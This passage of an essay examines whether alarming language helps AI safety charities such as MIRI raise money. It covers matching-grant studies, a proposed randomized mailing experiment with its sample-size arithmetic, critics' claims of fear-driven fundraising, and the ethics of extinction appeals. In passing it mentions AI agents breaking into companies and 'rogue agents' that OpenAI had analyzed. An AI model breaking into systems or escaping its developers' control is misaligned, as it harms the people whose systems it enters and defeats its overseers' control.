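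LessWrong was still publishing new posts in November 2026, so Lightcone, which runs it, probably raised the $1.4 million it said it needed to stay open or found the money elsewhere. If the appeal raised the money, it did about as well as MIRI's in the same month with almost no frightening language. But many of Lightcone's readers use its website every day and had good reason to believe they might lose it.

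The largest sum given to an organization with calm appeals came from an institution. Epoch AI is a research group that measures how fast AI is improving, and its *Support us* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. This grant is larger than the December drive, the match and both later gifts to MIRI combined. Epoch AI names only donors who give at least $70,000, more than thirteen times MIRI's mean gift, so readers can learn almost nothing about small donors from its list.

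This does not show that institutions prefer a calm tone. Epoch AI produces data that funders, companies and governments use, while MIRI campaigns for an international ban, so a funder might prefer Epoch AI's work even if both groups wrote their applications in the same tone. Moskovitz, who supplies much of Coefficient Giving's money, also gave MIRI $10 million in the same year.

Very large gifts also make averages useless at the Future of Life Institute, which has received more than 1,500 donations since it began. Buterin's $665.8 million alone, spread over 1,500 donations, would give a mean of about $444,000.

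### What else could have raised or lowered the totals

In *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007), Dean Karlan and John List tested matching grants by writing to about 50,000 past donors to a liberal American nonprofit. A third received an ordinary letter, and the rest were told that another donor would add one, two or three dollars for each dollar they gave. The offer raised the response rate from 1.8% to 2.2% and the money raised per letter by 19%. Adding three dollars worked no better than adding one.

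If matching had the same effect on MIRI's donors as on those in the experiment, MIRI would have raised about $1.5 million without the match, and the match would account for nearly $290,000 of what they gave. This estimate is rough because the people in the experiment gave about $45 each, less than 1% of MIRI's mean gift, and someone giving $30,000 may think harder about where the matching money would otherwise go. The effect could also have been larger, because MIRI's donors could see that the drive was short of the $1.6 million needed for the full match, and MIRI says many rallied at the end to secure it.

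A match is also a sign that a rich donor trusts the charity. For *Matched fundraising* (2011), Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul wrote to people who had attended the Bavarian State Opera. Recipients gave more when the letter mentioned that somebody had already given €60,000 than when it offered to use that money as a match. SFF's name in MIRI's appeal may therefore have helped partly as an endorsement. Both this effect and the effect of the match itself are unrelated to alarm.

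The drive, the match and the American tax year all ended on December 31, so we can't tell which deadline brought in the $582,427 given that day. A summer drive with a match would separate the effect of the tax deadline from that of the other two.

Cryptocurrency prices can affect how much an appeal raises. MIRI has received a lot of money from people who profited from cryptocurrency in boom years, and it notes that prices were down for much of the last quarter of 2025. If those donors gave less as a result, the total understates how well the appeal worked. PauseAI US benefited from a high price when Colbourn gave one bitcoin worth about $90,000, which would have brought in less than half as much a year earlier. He estimated that giving the bitcoin itself, which avoided British capital gains tax, let him donate about 32% more.

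Frightening news can make an organization write a more alarming letter and make its readers more willing to give. Alarm and income would then rise together even if the wording had no effect. PauseAI UK expects something like this, since it describes AI companies and the progress of AI as its "most effective marketing tool." The December 2026 fundraising drives will be especially hard to interpret because they follow a year in which AI agents broke into companies and well-known researchers warned of an imminent takeover.

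MIRI spent two decades building its readership, while PauseAI US was new when it held its drive. An appeal sent to 100,000 people should get more gifts than one sent to 5,000, even if the letter is worse. The published totals include only donors, so they don't show what share of readers gave. MIRI's 350 donors could be 1% of 35,000 readers or 10% of 3,500.

Some of these factors would make alarm look more effective than it is and others less effective, and we can't assume they cancel out. We could try to adjust for them statistically if we had a few hundred fundraising drives, but we have fewer than ten, and each differs from the others in almost every respect.

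### An experiment that would work

One organization would randomly split a single mailing list in half and send each half a different letter on the same day. The letters would differ only in how alarming they were, with the same match, deadline, budget and account of what a gift achieves. News, tax and the price of bitcoin would then affect both halves equally, and past donors would be spread between them by chance.

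The organization would not have to send anyone a false or exaggerated letter. If its staff put the chance of catastrophe at 60%, they could include that figure in one version and leave it out of the other.

The test should also vary the three elements of alarm separately. A high probability, frightening language and a claim that time is short can each be present or absent, which makes eight possible letters. Testing all eight needs no more people than testing two, because each comparison still uses the whole list. Half the recipients get one of the four letters with the probability, and the other half get one of the four without it. The same split applies to the other two elements. A larger list would be necessary only to find out how the elements work in combination, such as whether a deadline helps more when the letter also gives a probability.

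The list would have to be long. A common rule for comparing two response rates is

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

where n is the number of people who receive each version, p is the usual response rate and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose that 1% of recipients normally give and the charity wants to detect a rise to 1.2%. Then p is 0.01 and d is 0.002:

n = 16 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.002² = 39,600

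About 40,000 people would receive each version, or 80,000 in all. The charity would expect about 400 gifts from one half and 480 from the other.

The number 16 comes from the size of the difference we want to detect. The difference between the two groups' rates has a standard error of about √(2p(1 − p)/n). A real difference, d, must be about 2.8 standard errors for us to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives n = 2 × 2.8² × p(1 − p)/d². The 2 × 2.8² comes to 15.7, which people round up to 16. Because d is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people.

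MIRI has 4,872 past contributors, so it could send each version to about 2,400 people. That is enough to detect a doubling of the response rate from 1% to 2%, but not a much smaller change. The Future of Life Institute has more than 70,000 newsletter subscribers. With 35,000 people per version, it could detect a rise from 1% to a little over 1.2%, though it needs the money less than almost any other organization in the field. Several smaller organizations could also run the test together. Each would split its own list in half at random and compare the two halves. They would then average the differences, so that MIRI's readers were never compared with Forethought's.

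### Why a few huge gifts spoil the totals

The formula works for counting donors, but a charity wants to know which letter raises more money, and that is much harder to determine. If PauseAI US had sent two identical letters in 2024 and the same twelve people had given the same amounts, the letter that went to Colbourn would have raised at least $90,000 and the other at most $10,000. A fundraiser who looked only at the totals would have concluded that one letter was at least nine times as good as the other.

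A larger sample doesn't easily solve this. For sums of money, the rule becomes n = 16 × variance / d², where the variance measures how much the amount given varies across recipients and d is now in dollars. If 1% of people give $100 and everyone else gives nothing, the average is $1 per letter and the variance is about 99. Detecting a 20% increase, or 20 cents per letter, takes about 40,000 people per version, as before. If one person in every 100,000 also gives $90,000, the variance rises to about 81,000, and detecting the same 20 cents takes about 32 million people per version. No AI safety organization or other charity fundraiser has a list that large.

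A charity can deal with this by deciding how to treat large gifts before it sends the letters. It could count any gift above $1,000 as $1,000 in the main comparison and report the uncapped totals separately. It could also first remove known major donors from the list, since its director probably talks to them anyway. Either choice would make the result much more reliable, but it would apply only to ordinary donors, who supply a small part of the field's money.

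The charity should add up each person's gifts for a year, including monthly donations, and count everyone who received a letter, whether or not they opened it. An alarming letter might lead people to give in December instead of March, which would look like a success for three months. It might also persuade more people to give once and then unsubscribe. Miller and Krosnick suspected that repeated threats wear supporters out, and a year of records would be a first test of that idea among AI safety donors.

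No version of this experiment would work on people like Moskovitz, because there are too few of them to divide into groups, they meet the staff, and they read whatever they like before deciding. The best evidence about them would be their own account of why they gave, written before they know how the gift turned out. MIRI could start by asking its anonymous donor why they offered $2.9 million in January and what they had read before they got in touch.

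## Whether the need for donations shapes what organizations say

MIRI's anonymous donor could say what prompted the gift, but it is harder to find out whether the hope of such gifts influences an organization's warnings. An organization that depends on donations from worried people has a financial reason to keep them worried, and critics of the AI safety movement think this explains much of the alarm.

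### The critics' charge

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, made the accusation in April 2023 in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*. She thought OpenAI's Sam Altman was using frightening talk to market real products, but she was harsher on people for whom panic is "their product, their main career, and their source of income," and named Yudkowsky as a prime example. Her checklist for spotting a doomer includes the belief that scared people should support his work, followed by a dollar sign. In *The AI Dilemma's Panic-as-a-Business*, Weiss-Blatt (2023) added that the panic distracts people from real issues, but the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi did not support this claim.

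*You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that David Sacks, then President Trump's AI and crypto czar, went further in November 2025. He argued that Americans distrust AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires had spent $1 billion to make them distrust it. He cited Weiss-Blatt's research on the funding and a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by September 2026 several officials were attacking effective altruism by name, and the Department of War had tweeted "Americanism, not effective altruism."

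Weiss-Blatt's 2023 article describes organizations that attract money by spreading fear, which is almost the opposite of Sacks's theory that rich donors supplied the money first and the fear followed. If he is right, the main donors wanted the warning before anyone sent them an appeal, so alarm can't be a trick to get money from them.

Both critics are broadly right about where the money comes from. In Techdirt's *2023*, Weiss-Blatt counted half a billion dollars since 2014, mainly from Open Philanthropy. Her later total of more than $1 billion is plausible, since Manifund counted even more. Some details are wrong. She attributed nearly 90% of the Future of Life Institute's funds to Elon Musk, citing a 2021 budget of €4 million, but Buterin gave more than a hundred times that amount that year. With this corrected, the funding looks even more concentrated than she claimed.

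The totals are much weaker evidence of a publicity campaign, because they include technical research. A gap between China and the United States also can't show how donors affected American opinion, since the two countries differ in so many other ways. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. Forlini cites a later *Politico* poll that weakens this reply somewhat. In it, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, although by then they had also read about AI agents breaking into companies.

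The critics offer hardly any evidence about motive. They cite no internal messages, no former employees, and no organization that changed its warnings when its income changed. Adelstein pointed out that wealthy people agreeing that a risk is serious is no argument against it. Critics of the movement also have money behind them, though they could all be sincere. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Sacks launched his own AI super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that another super PAC, Leading the Future, started with more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman.

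A rival explanation is that the alarm serves the AI companies. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies fight regulation by talking about future risks, much as tobacco companies fought it by sowing doubt. Sacks thinks the same talk is hurting the industry. Big Technology's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* allows that the doomers may have reached their conclusions in good faith while other people exploit them.

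The best reply to the corporate version relies on dates. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, notes that Dario Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. So people who don't depend on donations or a share price also fear extinction. But 10% is far below MIRI's near-certainty, and a charity could start with a sincere fear and still exaggerate it. Alexander was defending company leaders, but one can also check whether a charity's leaders voiced their fears before they sought donations.

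### Four explanations

An organization that sounds alarmed might appeal to the public for money for at least four reasons. Its leaders may exaggerate because fear brings in donations. They may believe what they say and ask people who already agree with them, since those people are the most likely to give. Institutions may have refused to fund them, leaving only the public. Or the field may once have included organizations with more varied messages, and those whose messages raised no money have closed.

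| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Exaggeration | Warnings get louder when reserves run low; leaders privately give lower odds than they do in public |
| Sincerity | Leaders give the same warning when they need no money, and to people who will never donate; they act on it in their own lives |
| Rejection | Refusals from institutions come before the appeal to the public |
| Survival | Organizations that closed had messages that raised less money; the survivors need not have changed theirs |

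Survival is the least intuitive of these because it requires no bad motive. Suppose that 50 alarmed and 50 calm organizations start in the same year, and that 90% of the alarmed ones and 80% of the calm ones survive each year. After ten years, about 17 alarmed and 5 calm ones remain. More than three-quarters of the field is then alarmed, even though no organization has exaggerated or changed its message.

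The explanations can also be true together. For example, a sincere leader may turn to the public after being refused funding. People can also talk themselves into a belief that brings in money, and they would then pass every test of sincerity. Even a sincere warning can be wrong.

### MIRI's statements and its income

MIRI is a good test case because its message changed so much and its tax filings are public. The figures below come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which compiles those filings.

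| Year | Contributions | Spending | Net assets at year end | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $4.5M | $6.1M | $8.6M | Last public fundraiser until 2025 |
| 2020 | $7.6M | $7.7M | $9.6M | MIRI reports that its main research effort has "largely failed" |
| 2021 | $25.8M | $6.8M | $29.6M | MIRI scales back its technical research |
| 2022 | $1.6M | $5.3M | $23.8M | Yudkowsky posts "Death with Dignity" on April 1 |
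| 2023 | $1.2M | $6.9M | $19.7M | Yudkowsky calls in *Time* for a shutdown of large AI training runs; MIRI turns to communications and policy |
| 2024 | $0.6M | $6.5M | $15.2M | MIRI calls catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspend frontier AI research |

The "largely failed" quotation comes by way of Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site.

MIRI had unusually little reason to frighten people into giving when Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity." It had just had its best year ever for contributions, and it started 2022 with enough money for more than four years at its previous rate of spending. A post suggesting that humanity will probably not survive is also a poor way to persuade people that their money will help.

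MIRI then kept up the warnings for three years while its contributions shrank. From 2022 through 2024 it received $3.4 million and spent $18.7 million. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) shows that it took in $595,907 from donors and $894,015 from its investments in 2024. MIRI therefore didn't need money coming in to keep warning people. The decline doesn't mean that the darker message put donors off, because MIRI wasn't running fundraisers.

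MIRI had planned a fundraiser for 2024, but late that year it still had two years of reserves because the stock market had done well and it had spent less than expected. In an update on the Effective Altruism Forum, it told readers that it did not urgently need funds. When one reader complained that the update included little about what MIRI had done that year, an employee agreed and said that donors could reasonably wait for a proper appeal the following year. In the same update, MIRI said that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely. A charity that was exaggerating the danger to raise money would be unlikely to tell donors that they could wait.

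The exaggeration theory could still hold if MIRI, whose leaders could see that its reserves would run out, planned to frighten an audience for a few years before asking it for money, but that would have been a slow and risky way to raise funds. In its 2024 update, MIRI suggested that the new message might be easier to fund than the old research, partly because the argument was simpler and less technical. It also acknowledged that fundraising might become harder and force it to cut its plans drastically. The December 2025 drive fell well short of its target.

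Critics could also point to pay. According to ProPublica, Yudkowsky earned $188,233 from MIRI in 2022, $573,477 in 2023 and $599,970 in 2024. The filings do not include a reason for the increase. MIRI was drawing down its reserves in those years, so the raise does not suggest that the warnings were bringing in money, and it had paid another employee, Edward Kmett, almost exactly as much in 2021. Still, the salary gives Yudkowsky a personal interest in MIRI's finances, and a donor could fairly ask about it. Soares earned $236,614 in 2024. Gioino reported that Soares had not added to his retirement account for a decade, which is some evidence that he believes what he says, although people also neglect their pensions for other reasons.

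Rejection by institutions doesn't explain MIRI's change of tone. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records a grant of $2,652,500 in February 2019, and a record $7.7 million followed in April 2020, according to Longterm Wiki. By June 2022 Open Philanthropy had given MIRI almost $15 million, according to MIRI's Effective Altruism Forum entry. Most of that supported the kind of research MIRI was about to abandon. Institutions may have refused MIRI grants later, which could help explain why it turned to the public in 2025, but its dark message was three years old by then. Rejection is a better explanation for PauseAI US, which appealed to the public after SFF's main round gave it nothing. Even so, the refusal only changed whom the group asked for money, since it already wanted a pause.

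Sincerity best fits MIRI's record, but the timeline can't rule out survival, which concerns which organizations last rather than what their leaders intend. MIRI could ignore the public's taste from 2022 to 2024 because it had received money earlier, much of it from people who had profited from cryptocurrency. Five of the twelve largest contributors listed in MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* are cryptocurrency investors or developers. A group with the same message but no such donors might have closed in 2023, and researchers would not be studying it now.

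The pressure has since returned. Moskovitz's $10 million and the anonymous $2.9 million will help spread MIRI's message, whatever anyone's motives, while groups that raised nothing will have to cut staff. To find out whether alarm has helped organizations survive, researchers would need a list of every AI safety group that asked the public for money in a given year, such as 2015, including those that no longer exist. They could then rate the old appeals for alarm without knowing which groups had survived.

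In the tax return it signed in November 2025, two months after the book came out, MIRI still gave its mission as ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact." That wording had probably just stayed on the form from earlier years, but somebody who compared only MIRI's tax returns would conclude that its tone had not darkened.

### Pressure to sound calmer

An organization that depends on institutions might have the opposite problem and say less than it fears. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies. The movement does have financial ties to the industry. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic, as The Philadelphia Inquirer notes. Redwood Research, which OpenAI asked to analyze its rogue agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving,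 according to Stan.

A research group in that position has several reasons to be tactful. It needs the next grant, it may want access to the companies' models, and some of its staff may hope to work there. Some donors would also object to a pause on principle. One commenter on Chen's questions for grantmakers had talked to Anthropic employees who seemed to think that a slowdown in AI would bring down the whole economy. A charity that hopes for donations from these employees has a reason not to call for a slowdown.

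This kind of pressure is hard to detect. Critics can quote a charity's exaggerations, but not the stronger warnings it decided against publishing. When Sacks attacked Open Philanthropy, its spokesperson told Roytburg about the benefits of technology and mentioned "unprecedented risks," without naming extinction. That may have been tact toward a hostile official, or it may be what the foundation thinks. MIRI complained in 2024 that few scientists were "candidly explaining" the situation to policymakers or the public, but MIRI has an interest in being seen as more candid than others.

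Other evidence suggests that the pressure is weaker than Williams fears. Moskovitz gave $10 million to an organization that wants to stop the race he would profit from through his Anthropic shares, and funders such as Astralis warn of extinction in their own calls for proposals. But these examples come from funders, and applicants may be more cautious than funders would like.

An anonymous survey could test for both exaggeration and understatement. Employees would give their probability of catastrophe and say when they expect it, and a researcher would compare their answers with what their employer tells the public. If the typical employee said 30% and the annual appeal didn't mention catastrophe, the organization would be understating its fears. It would be exaggerating if the typical employee said 5% and the appeal said that everyone will probably die, and Weiss-Blatt would then have the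 evidence of motive she now lacks.

### When a frightening appeal is honest

It would be odd for a charity that believes AI may kill everyone to ask for money to prevent extinction without mentioning extinction. A doctor who tells a patient about a tumor also frightens him, and we don't usually call that manipulation. An appeal becomes dishonest when the fear it causes depends on something the charity doesn't believe, or on leaving out something that would change the donor's mind.

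The second kind of dishonesty is easy to commit with true sentences. Suppose that a charity's five researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The letter could say "Our researchers put the risk as high as 90%." This would be true, but most readers would conclude that the staff expect disaster, when the typical estimate is 10%. A letter can mislead about timing in the same way, because "It could happen within two years" can be true of something that probably won't happen by then.

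MIRI's 2025 appeal is a mixed example. MIRI warned donors of "large error bars" on its budget and said it didn't know whether it would hire one or two more people for its communications team or many more. It expressed no such uncertainty about its claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. If its leaders are that sure, a hedge would misrepresent their view. But they could have added that most AI researchers give much lower odds, which a donor new to the subject would want to know and might easily not learn from a fundraising page.

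Charities also owe donors a believable account of what the money will do. Someone who has just read that his children may die is unlikely to ask about reserves, so the charity has to volunteer that information. MIRI's 2025 appeal did so but, like most in the field, didn't explain how the work would make extinction less likely. An honest explanation might read, "We think this gives governments a better chance of agreeing to stop, but we can't tell you by how much."

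Extinction appeals are dangerous in a way that famine appeals mostly aren't, because they set no natural limit on how much to give. Colbourn argued that there is no point in being rich when the world ends. The same logic applies to a pension or an emergency fund, and somebody frightened enough might give those away too. A charity can't check every donor's bank balance, but it can tell readers not to give money they may need, and it could offer to return any gift within 30 days. The risk of extinction will look much the same a month later, so a donor who changes his mind by then was probably acting on panic.

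### Repeated emergencies

Weiss-Blatt ended her 2023 Techdirt article by asking whether the doomers would ever admit they were wrong if the catastrophe didn't come, and she thought they wouldn't. The question is fair, and the answer depends on exactly what they predicted.

If a charity puts the chance of disaster at 10% a year and that estimate is correct, there is still about a 59% chance of five years without a disaster (0.9^5), so five quiet years should hardly change a reader's mind. If the charity says 60% a year, five quiet years would have only a 1% chance under its estimate, and readers should stop believing it if they occur. A charity that says only "this may be the year" gives readers no way to tell which case they are in, and many will notice only that they received five frightening letters and no disaster happened.

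MIRI's central claim has a different problem, which is that donors can't test it in time. The claim is about what will happen if someone builds superintelligence, so uneventful years before then don't count against it. It is reasonable to make such a prediction, but by the time anyone can check it, it will be too late for donors to change their decision. They have to judge MIRI by nearer-term predictions, such as whether AI agents would break out of their developers' systems. Organizations that published that prediction before July 2026 deserve more credit than those that said only afterwards that they had expected it.

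Claims that time is short need the same treatment. Soares in 2015, MIRI in 2025 and Gates in 2026 described different windows of opportunity, and each may have been right. But a donor who has followed the field since 2015 has been hearing about closing windows for eleven years, and few appeals explain whether the last one closed and, if it did, why there is still work to fund.

A false emergency also harms other organizations. The officials who attack effective altruism don't distinguish between a group that predicts doom and one that studies bargaining between AI systems, and many donors probably don't either. A charity that exaggerates keeps the donations its letter brings in, but the whole field becomes less trusted. Institutional funders support enough organizations to care about that. For example, SFF, which used to ask applicants for percentages about their spending plans, could ask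 for percentages about their public warnings, along with a list of the deadlines they have previously announced.
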